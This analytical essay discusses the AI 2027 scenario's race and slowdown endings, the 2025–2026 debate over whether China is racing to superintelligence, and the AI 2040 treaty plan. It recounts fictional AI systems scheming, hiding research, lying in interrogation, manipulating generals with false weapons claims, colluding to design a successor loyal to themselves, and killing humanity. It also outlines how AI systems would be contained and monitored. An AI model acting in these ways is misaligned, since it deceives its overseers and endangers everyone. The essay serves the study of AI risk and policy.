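In AI 2027, after the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies a few quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The Chinese General Secretary fears that the United States will use AI to overthrow his government, and his own safety researchers have convinced him that the systems may be dangerous in themselves. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause. Most Americans support negotiations, but OpenBrain tells the President there is no reason to stop while they are winning.

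This undermines part of Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties. He expected both governments to reject restraint because both would want to win. In the story, the losing government wants a pause more as its position gets worse, while the leading one sees less reason to grant it. The Americans say in September that they can't stop because China is too close, then in November that they don't need to because China is falling behind. Leaders who accept both arguments will always have a reason not to negotiate.

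Agent-5 also learns to use the race to its advantage. It offers the government help with cyberattacks and with a decisive victory over China, and gets more freedom in return. In 2028 it persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments open special zones where the AI systems can direct the construction of robot factories without the usual rules.

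In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that is supposed to serve both peoples. But the American and Chinese systems have secretly designed it to serve themselves. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

China is therefore both the excuse for ignoring the warning and the reason for building a robot army. The excuse matters more, because AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, and most of the military build-up comes later. Without the build-up, Agent-5 might have needed longer to take over, but the government already trusted it and it was about to run much of the economy.

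### The slowdown ending gets its time from other companies' chips

In the other branch, the committee decides to slow down because of public anger and fear of the system. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, and questions copies in isolation. The copies tell contradictory lies, and the researchers work out that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries that would have helped people understand AI systems. OpenBrain shuts it down.

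The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, which makes it easier to supervise but much less useful. It speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent keeps improving its own systems, and by December they are about as capable as OpenBrain's, so OpenBrain has lost its lead.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain regains the lead over DeepCent because it has more computing power. In November the President used the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and sell it most of their computing power. The competitors' leaders agreed to this and got positions in the merged project. The merger raised OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, and its advantage over DeepCent from two times to five times. In earlier years a brilliant team could make up for a shortage of chips,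 as DeepSeek had seemed to do, but AI systems now do all the research in both countries, so the side with more chips can run more researchers and more experiments.

American cyberattacks help too, slowing DeepCent by about a quarter in December and by 40 per cent in February 2028. That February, OpenBrain's newest system speeds up research 200-fold, while DeepCent's speeds it up 150-fold. By then OpenBrain has also found a way to train systems with the intended goals. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick solution that doesn't work.

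Aschenbrenner wrote that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. In AI 2027, OpenBrain finds a margin because a lead in computing power can replace a lead in time. This is a useful correction, but it applies only to a country with idle or duplicated resources to combine. It also depends on OpenBrain's good luck in solving, in about three months, a problem that had defeated everyone else. If that had taken a year, the extra chips would not have helped against a rival that kept working.

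Even after the merger, China considers going to war unless both sides slow down, because it can see that the United States is building an advantage China will never overcome. In December the diplomats discuss a joint pause, a shared research project and an international inspectorate. Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to verify an agreement, but neither government fully trusts the technology or wants to appear to give in. The two sides agree on nothing, and the Americans tighten export controls and require tracking devices in all chips. Congress was debating a similar tracking requirement two months after the story appeared.

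In the US, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials now controls the strongest AI, and a few of them dream of ruling the world. In April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, and its safety researchers disagree about whether it is aligned. Some people beg for more time before it designs still more capable systems. The committee has slowed down once before, but this time they don't get the delay, because DeepCent is again close behind.

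The treaty comes in July 2028 as a result of American success. The two countries' AI systems negotiate it, and DeepCent's system secretly betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources of space. The American system is loyal to its owners and tells the White House everything. Humanity survives in this ending, but China's leaders have signed an agreement whose real terms they don't know.

### Would a three-month pause have lost the lead?

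The story contains enough numbers to test the argument that OpenBrain's leaders make in September. Suppose that they stop all work on more capable systems for three months while everyone else continues. The American competitors were about six months behind in July, and DeepCent was about two months behind from August to October. In the simplest calculation, each rival gains three months:

| Rival | Before the pause | After the pause |
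|---|---|---|
| American companies | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |
| DeepCent | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| DeepCent, if it had not stolen Agent-2 | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |

OpenBrain loses its lead only to DeepCent, which is close behind largely because of the theft. With better security, OpenBrain could probably have taken the safety team's advice and stayed first. Aschenbrenner's demand that American companies secure their models therefore matters for safety as well as national power.

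The table's figure for the American companies is based on the products they release in July, and they may have better ones in private. The last row assumes that the mid-2026 gap would have stayed the same. It might well have grown, since China had fewer chips and weaker models, although spies were also sending it OpenBrain's ideas. The table also assumes that nobody else responds to the pause by slowing down or racing harder.

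The largest simplification is in the phrase "two months behind", which could mean that DeepCent has reached the point where OpenBrain was two months earlier. At half of OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent would need four months to reach OpenBrain's current position, so OpenBrain could pause for three months and still be ahead. But DeepCent's work would speed up as its systems improved, so it would probably need less than four months.

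The slowdown branch provides a rough check. In December, two months after the vote, DeepCent's system is about as good as OpenBrain's. But OpenBrain is by then using a weaker system than Agent-4 and doesn't return to Agent-4's October level until January. DeepCent therefore may not have reached that level in December either, though it has clearly passed it by February. A three-month pause starting in October would have ended with the two companies close together. American cyberattacks were slowing DeepCent in that branch, so a pause without them would have been somewhat riskier.

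OpenBrain's leaders were right that they could lose their lead by pausing, but wrong to equate that with giving China control of the future. Even without the merger, OpenBrain had twice DeepCent's computing power and could have started again from a roughly equal position. The company would have given up a small lead and gained three months to find out whether its AI was plotting against it.

### Take China away, or the American rivals

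Without a Chinese project, OpenBrain's leaders could have paused in September for almost six months and kept first place, and they were already interested in pausing. The President would also have had less reason to ignore the companies that asked for regulation in July. Officials believed they had to keep developing AI or lose catastrophically to China, and they knew the public hated AI. In July, 25 per cent of Americans approved of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapproved.

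Some of the danger would remain without a rival country. Agent-4 would still turn against its makers, because its training rewards success much more reliably than honesty. The evidence against it would still be ambiguous, and the committee members would still want to keep their power. They might have voted to continue for those reasons alone, but since two votes decide the matter, the Chinese threat could plausibly have changed the result.

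Removing the American competitors instead would not change the September argument, because DeepCent would still be two months behind and nobody on the committee mentions a domestic rival. The company race affects earlier events. It is one of OpenBrain's two reasons for automating AI research so quickly, and it prompts OpenBrain to release the smaller version of Agent-3. It probably also contributes to the poor security that lets China steal Agent-2, though OpenBrain might have been just as impatient with only China to beat.

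The slowdown ending, however, depends on OpenBrain's competitors. They own the computers that OpenBrain takes over, about 30 per cent of the world's total. Their leaders are also more worried about OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is, which helps persuade them to join. These companies made the race more dangerous in 2026, but in 2027 the government can draw on them. It can't do the same with DeepCent, because no law lets the President buy its data centres.

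In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors match its public models in 2026, ask for regulation in 2027, and in one ending lose their companies. DeepCent catches up completely in the same ending. One critic was therefore wrong to complain that OpenBrain has no competition except DeepCent, and that DeepCent appears only to show readers how inferior it is. He also thought the story was just what OpenAI would want to read to investors, but investors might be put off by a story in which the company's AI kills its shareholders.

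But the critic noticed a real weakness in how the story treats the American competitors, which have no names, plans or important systems of their own. Their one attempt to change events fails immediately, and they are never close enough to OpenBrain to affect the decision about Agent-4. If two of them had been one month behind instead of six, a three-month pause would have put OpenBrain behind them as well as DeepCent, and removing China from the race would not have been enough to let OpenBrain pause without losing its lead. A law that bound every American company would then have been as important as anything the President could do about China. Cotra expects the top companies to be about that close when AI begins to automate research, and the AI Futures Project also used a one-month gap in its 2026 story about competing superhuman systems.

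The story's account of China is more detailed but less certain. Its General Secretary is sceptical at first but changes his mind within months and directs most of his country's AI resources to one goal. Whether China's real leaders want to race to superintelligence is disputed. If they don't, the September argument wrongly assumes that the US has a rival in that race.

### What the authors intended

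Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as a prediction, not a recommendation. Kokotajlo and Lifland say emphatically that, unlike some writers, they are not trying to make their prediction come true, and they hope it doesn't. To prepare, the authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players acted out the decisions, and asked more than 100 people for comments. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

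The race ending of AI 2027 was written first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. The slowdown ending returns to the October decision and follows what seemed the most likely way for people to stay in control from there. It was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad position. It therefore shows what might save an American project that has let things go this far, but it isn't a recommendation for how governments should prepare.

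AI 2027 also expresses doubt that OpenBrain would catch Agent-4 at all. It says a system this capable could very plausibly hide its scheming, and that it is unclear how hard a real company would look. If nobody had found the scheming, there would have been no memo, no vote and no argument about China. The race would have done its damage earlier, by leaving the company too few people and too little time to look.

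*AI 2027* endorses the vote to slow down over the vote to continue, but rejects many of the other choices in both branches. In 2025 its authors promised "quite different" recommendations, and in 2026 they published *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to stop the race.

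## 2025–2026: the dispute over whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders keep using Agent-4 partly because they fear a Chinese project two months behind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the real United States has such a rival. He calls the US–China race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" and fears that people who believe in it may bring it about.

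Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, discussed the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. At the time, they thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a stronger claim in 2025 in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article he wrote for The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. They argued that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using China as the excuse.

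Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke drew their evidence mostly from Chinese policy. The government wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports, so it was trying to get computing power and data to firms of every size. Most of its influential advisers doubted that AGI was near, and its leaders hadn't made AGI a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a vast state effort like the Manhattan Project. They did see growing interest in safety. In February 2025, for example, Chinese AI experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, with government support.

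### How companies used China in Washington

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released *When the chips are down*, a study of how the technology industry promoted the China argument. Liu presented much of its material in May in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Her examples begin in 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration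 asked for ideas for its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used the Chinese threat to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Companies also cited competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that China couldn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs the chips, said America would win by sharing its technology with the world.

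Some advocates of the race had motives other than profit. Under President Biden, the people who shaped policy on China included researchers worried about a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra's former employer, funded two of the research groups involved. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Liu discloses.

This history helps explain why American officials heard so much about Chinese AGI. It doesn't settle whether China is pursuing AGI, because a company can exaggerate a threat that is partly real.

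### Four claims about the race

Critics of the race story make at least four different claims, often in the same article:

1. China isn't trying to build superintelligence.
2. China is trying, but can't catch up soon.
3. The winner wouldn't dominate everyone else for long.
4. Talk of a race creates the race.

A critic can't consistently make all four arguments. China is either trying to build superintelligence or it isn't. If Chinese companies match every American advance within months, an American lead won't last, but that also means China can catch up. If talk of a race can start one, China could still join next year even though it isn't interested now.

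The claims also affect the decision to pause in different ways. In the invented example of a company deciding whether to pause, a close rival raised the threshold for pausing from a 10 per cent chance of danger to 40 per cent. If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, or can't catch up during the pause, the threshold returns to 10 per cent. If China is close behind but the lead is worth nothing, the threshold falls only to 20 per cent, because China might still cause the catastrophe itself.

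These figures leave out the company's American competitors. If those competitors would cause the catastrophe anyway, proving that China isn't racing won't make pausing alone much more attractive to the company.

### Is China trying?

The best evidence that the Chinese state isn't racing comes from its plans and its use of resources. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit the country to one. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Most importantly, the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need to do.

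Some Chinese companies have bigger ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta as established companies aiming for superintelligence. Liu replies that such Chinese companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI would first need a body that can act in the physical world.

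State plans may be a poor guide to what Chinese AI companies will do. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), an essay for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin writes that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. Graylin, who has worked in the technology industries of both countries for 35 years, describes Chinese AI companies as competing with each other just to survive. China therefore has its own commercial race, which could produce dangerous systems even if no official wanted them. But Graylin notes that the state can still direct these companies when it thinks an important national interest is at stake.

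Published plans might also conceal a secret programme, as Soviet promises about germ warfare did. But the data centres for a Chinese project on the scale of DeepCent would be hard to hide completely.

The American government may not be racing to superintelligence either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to do that. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For some officials, winning means that the rest of the world buys American chips and software, a contest that does not require anyone to skip safety tests on a superhuman system.

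Evidence up to October 2026 suggests that the Chinese state isn't racing to superintelligence, but a Chinese developer could still build it. A system capable of taking over would be just as dangerous even if its makers had only wanted it to run factories.

### Can China catch up?

China's main weakness is a shortage of advanced chips. It can't buy the most advanced machines for making them, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes a May 2026 estimate by Anthropic that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. The estimate assumes a policy that Anthropic was campaigning for, so it isn't a neutral count of the chips each country had in 2026.

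China's government has also made the chip shortage worse. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it. According to Graylin, remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had not sold any there by spring 2026. Beijing apparently cared more about developing its own chip industry than about getting the best available chips quickly.

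Chinese models have nevertheless come close to American ones. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites older figures, in which the performance gap fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Anthropic expected open-source projects, foreign developers and others to take longer, between six and 18 months, to match Mythos, its most powerful model in spring 2026. Graylin's and Anthropic's estimates could both be roughly right, because Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 50 organisations and a comparison of products on general sale would not include it.

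It is hard to know how much of the catching up depends on copying. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that the race is an illusion. They repeat Anthropic's charge that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Anthropic's models in more than 16 million exchanges. Graylin answers that practically every company distils its competitors' models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's papers on AI. He adds that the American company Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese one.

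Criminal cases show that some people have gone further than distillation. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms, and a jury later convicted him. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China and other places. These cases prove demand for American secrets and chips, but not that the buyers wanted superintelligence, since the same chips can run ordinary commercial products such as shopping assistants.

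The export controls may slow China down now but strengthen it later. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, with answers weighted by confidence, 63 per cent agreed that the controls would substantially raise China's presence in the chip industry over the next ten years, and 4 per cent disagreed. One respondent, Pinelopi Goldberg, said her research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China down.

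China's chip shortage will also matter more if AI systems take over AI research. China might therefore be two months behind in 2026 and still fall far behind later, as DeepCent does after the American companies merge in *AI 2027*.

### Would winning last?

Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI race has no finish line. The space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon, but a country with the best AI could lose its lead the next month. Its discoveries also help its rivals. When OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could improve its answers by reasoning for longer, competitors knew that this approach was worth trying, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission.

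Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries and companies have kept their leads in chip-making machines and stealth aircraft for decades. They think AI is different because its methods spread through published papers, public products and researchers who change jobs. But advanced AI also needs chips and data centres, which are much harder to copy.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues collected papers for RAND and a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania on whether even the best AI could disarm a country with nuclear weapons. One contributor, James Fearon, argues that a nuclear state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The contributors disagree about whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all, or would mainly put destructive weapons within reach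 of more people.

Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't rule out lasting dominance. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that it would require AI to speed up AI research, and the leader to reach a point after which it could keep or extend its advantage indefinitely. He thinks it plausible that AI development will reach such a point. He mainly objects to people who treat this possibility as an established fact and assume that China is already acting on it.

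The military value of a lead depends heavily on how fast the technology is advancing when the leader gets ahead. If a rival always needs four months to copy a discovery, that delay would rarely decide a war at the ordinary pace of progress. At ten times that pace, it would equal just over three years of ordinary progress. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027, it would equal about 17 years, close to the gap that Leopold Aschenbrenner saw in the Gulf War.

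Arbel and Tokson doubt that research could speed up this much for long, because each further advance usually takes more effort and because hardware and electricity would run short. They also expect the rival to catch up once its own AI starts doing research. A Lowy Institute essay makes a narrower claim, which seems easier to defend. Its author expects Chinese laboratories to build a superintelligence soon after an American one appears, so an advantage that isn't decisive immediately may never become so.

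But leaders who expect permanent dominance may take the same risks whether or not they are right. Another Lowy Institute essay describes a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that their systems are unsafe but are more afraid of coming second. Each then has a reason to launch an unfinished system before the other does. Evidence that a lead would be brief could reduce this fear, but only if both governments believed it.

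### Does talk of a race create one?

Like Aschenbrenner's critics, Arbel and Tokson fear that American talk of racing for dominance will push China into a race, which Americans would then see as proof that they were right. They describe this as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself frighten the other.

Samm Sacks, an expert on China's technology policy, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. The US government had just published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. American talk of a race can therefore weaken people in China who might support restraint.

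China could also respond without joining the race. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping might reasonably fear an American attack while the United States is ahead. China could then try to take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. It might start by demanding customs duties on the island's imports, leaving Washington to decide whether to fight over them. In that case the danger comes from a country that thinks it can't win the race and tries to cut off the leader's chip supply. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

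There is less evidence that talk of a race has made China pursue superintelligence. American politicians and executives have been describing a race since 2017, but critics who fear this talk also say that China still isn't racing. If they are right, nine years of such talk haven't made China race. China did react strongly to the chip controls, but by trying to make its own chips, and it was reacting more to US policy than to talk of a race. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks about AI.

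This could change quickly. A Chinese official could dismiss American speeches about superintelligence as science fiction in 2018, but might take them more seriously once American AI was visibly doing most of its own research.

People who favour racing can accept that rivals will react, but *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that they then have to defend the more demanding claim that racing is still America's best choice after China has responded. Among the contributors to the RAND papers, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between the powers more stable, while Miles Brundage expects unrestrained competition to end in disaster. According to Perry World House, the Pennsylvania centre, they and their colleagues disagreed about whether the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than the race to reach it.

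### How China might be drawn in

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues write that China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". But they think China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Two of them, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had argued in 2025 that states shouldn't race to AGI.

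They then describe three dangers for the United States if it provokes such a race. It could lose, or it could cause a war, since each side would struggle to judge the other's strength and might fear a sudden attack. The third danger is that one of the two countries could build a superintelligence that nobody can control. One careless developer would be enough to cause this, and it would threaten the winner as much as the loser.

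Rendall and colleagues don't identify what would persuade China to race, but their discussion of war suggests one possibility. They think politicians will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive attack unlikely. They would rely on this much less if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Seeing this happen in the United States could also lead China to start a crash programme, and by then it would be late for the two governments to begin building trust.

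Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend measures that make sense whether or not China is racing. The United States could do more safety research and publish the results, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also want Chinese experts to take part in existing international meetings on AI safety. They are less confident about a ban on superintelligence, since better algorithms may eventually let people build it on widely available hardware.

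### AI 2027's China and the real one

*AI 2027* has a chapter called "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026. That date has passed, so readers can now compare the chapter with the evidence.

| China in *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | The real China in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The General Secretary commits the country to the AI race | The Five-Year Plan promises to explore ways to develop general AI |
| The state begins to nationalise AI research | Private companies compete fiercely with each other |
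| The government builds an enormous data centre for a national project | Transformer finds no concerted move to centralise computing power |
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI | Anthropic expects an American advantage of about 11 to 1 if controls tighten |
| The leading company is about six months behind | Graylin puts the gap at two to three months |

Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to have been wrong about the Chinese government, at least about the date. They were closer on computing power. In their story, American companies have seven times as much as China by August 2027. A ratio of 11 to 1 would leave China with about 8 per cent of the total if only the two countries had chips.

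In *AI 2027*, a national project isn't enough for China to close the gap with the leading American models, and DeepCent gets within two months only after Chinese spies steal Agent-2. In reality, Chinese companies may have come just as close through their own research, published ideas and copied model outputs, without a national project or any known theft of a leading American model. If so, *AI 2027* exaggerated how much a close Chinese rival would need the Chinese state.

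A real OpenBrain could easily have a Chinese competitor two months behind, as in *AI 2027*. But a Chinese government that isn't racing has less reason than the one in the story to protect that competitor from regulation. China already reviews AI models before their public release, as Graylin notes. Its officials could also order a private company to wait. A joint pause might therefore be easier for an American president to get than it is in the story.

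Much of the early Chinese-language coverage of *AI 2027* left out the US–China race. It described AI that improves itself and escapes control, but not the Chinese spies or the General Secretary's change of mind. Editors may have had political reasons for leaving these out, so the omission doesn't show that people in China found a race implausible. It does make it less likely that the story alarmed the Chinese public into supporting a race, though Chinese officials can read the English version.

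### Which stories survive?

If the critics are right that China isn't trying to build superintelligence, most of the older failure stories would hardly change. The teams in the 2013 model could be companies, and Cotra's story gives Magma no rival. Critch's production web consists of companies under pressure from other companies.

The critics' evidence counts against a sprint to superintelligence, but it makes Christiano's second story, from 2021, more believable. In that story, the United States and China compete to automate factories and weapons, and this competition gradually leads to a loss of control without anyone trying to finish a superintelligence first. A China that puts AI into every industry, as the critics describe, fits this story better than a China with a secret AGI laboratory.

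The war in Clymer's story could also happen without a race, because it depends on distrust between governments. Officials who had heard for years about a Chinese project that didn't exist might be especially likely to believe false reports about a Chinese superweapon.

*AI 2027* would lose more of its plot. The US and Chinese AI systems couldn't conspire to design Consensus-1 if China had no superintelligence. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's progress would no longer stop the committee from giving its safety researchers more time. The vote on Agent-4 could still take place if American competitors were a month behind OpenBrain, but the argument for continuing would be weaker. OpenBrain would be risking everyone's lives to avoid coming second in a market, and the President could order its competitors to pause as well.

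A version with only American companies would therefore have to explain why the government doesn't step in. One explanation, from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues' study of lobbying, is that the companies tell officials that regulation would hand victory to China. Real officials already make similar arguments. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". The committee in *AI 2027* could vote the same way even if there were no rival Chinese project, as long as enough members believed there was one.

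In that version, an intelligence agency could correct the mistake by reporting that China had no such project, or the President could correct it by accepting China's offer of a pause and sending inspectors. In the original story DeepCent is real, so better information about it would only confirm the committee's fears.

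## July 2026: AI 2040, a story in which a US–China deal stops the race

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a second long scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to end their race. It describes a plan, called Plan A, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, the companies in the story would have built it in 2030.

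The AI Futures Project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "plausible enough to aim for". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the writers had the United States make only good decisions, while all others behave realistically and cheat when it benefits them.

Most AI policy proposals are abstract enough to suit many possible futures. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, argues that this makes them hard to judge, since a plan that nobody has worked through step by step is more likely to contain hidden contradictions. Plan A is therefore worked through in the same way that failure stories work through a danger.

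### From the deal to 2040

In the late 2020s, several alarming advances convince the US government that it has lost control of AI. Its analysts warn that if America slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage, so the President proposes rules for both countries. China's leaders accept because they have similar fears and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

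From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models in licensed data centres, under a limit on how capable the models may be. The US and Chinese governments raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, though they have no real vote.

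In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit when AI reaches roughly the level of the best human minds. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment and most of the world's other problems. People don't have to trust them fully, because the data centres are built to contain them. The network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them for suspicious behaviour. These precautions wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so nobody builds one yet.

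The economy meanwhile grows enormously, and each American's annual dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But uneven growth could restart the race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The governments therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties can monitor. *AI 2027* also has special zones, but they exempt robot factories from the usual rules.

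Around 2040, when people are very confident that their AI systems are aligned, they give the systems control over a few things that could end civilisation, such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, soon follows. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says this timing is for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the systems advise it.

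### How each side checks the other

The deal has to work even if both governments are trying to cheat. Its inspectors focus on chips because very few companies can design or make advanced ones, and almost all of those companies are in the United States, China or places that depend on one of them. The governments order the companies to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors into the factories to track every new chip.

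Existing chips are harder to account for. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and investigators trace the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5 per cent. The owners then move these chips to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country can inspect them.

The auditors must also find out what the chips are doing without seeing every secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one design for governments that distrust each other. It combines devices that record network traffic, software that analyses it, and defences against evasion and leaks. The system might enforce a rule that AI systems must reason in a form people can read. Alexander expects such equipment to take one or two years to prepare, so a government that waits for a crisis to start may not have it in time.

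A country that cheated openly would gain little, because the other side would see it and respond. A secret project would have only the missing 1.5 per cent of the country's chips, which at constant efficiency would need about 67 years to do the computing that all of them could do in one. Better algorithms would shorten this, and the AI Futures Project estimates that it would take somewhat more than a decade before a secret project could produce a decisive advantage. This estimate matters more than the percentage, because a secret project only needs to exceed the limit set for the licensed data centres, not outcompute them.

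### Four principles

The AI Futures Project summarises Plan A in four parts. The first is to gain time by delaying superintelligence. The second is to make all AI research public, which helps inspectors and lets outsiders join the debate about safety. Publishing the research also weakens the motive to make AI more capable, since a company that pays for a discovery must share it with its competitors.

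The third is to let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. No single group then has as much power as the small committee that controls the best AI in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

The fourth is "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine in which each side can destroy the other. A long slowdown leaves the world with many chips that nobody is using to make AI more capable. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides could put them all to work and cause a very fast intelligence explosion. The plan is for both to lose their computing power instead. The controls eventually include software on the chips that lets either government halt them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

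The threat of halting the chips should discourage anyone from leaving the deal to try to race ahead. But by the mid-2030s both economies would depend on those chips, so halting them would be ruinous. A government might doubt that its rival would do so over a small violation, and a false alarm could be extremely expensive.

### What happened to the obstacles in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss a joint pause and fail to agree. *AI 2040* addresses some of the reasons for that failure in detail and assumes that others don't exist.

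| Obstacle in *AI 2027* | What changes in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|
| Neither government fully trusts the means of verification | The plot explains how inspectors find chips and monitor data centres |
| China fears falling permanently behind | The limit rises equally for both countries |
| Spies can steal a model and erase the leader's advantage | Secure data centres protect the models, and the research is public anyway |
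| American leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning | The President is wise enough to offer a tie |
| Company leaders advise against a deal and would lose power through it | The government overrules them |

*AI 2040* explains the first three changes but largely assumes the last two. China's consent was never the main difficulty in *AI 2027*. The alarming advances in *AI 2040* give the President a reason to act, but they could persuade another president to race harder.

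American political will is therefore an assumption in *AI 2040*, as racing is in Ajeya Cotra's story of Magma. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are studying how the leading country might stop, so they assume that it wants to. The real American government may not want to stop. Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, after the elections of November 2026, that President Trump was strongly opposed to pacing AI and to any binding regulation of it.

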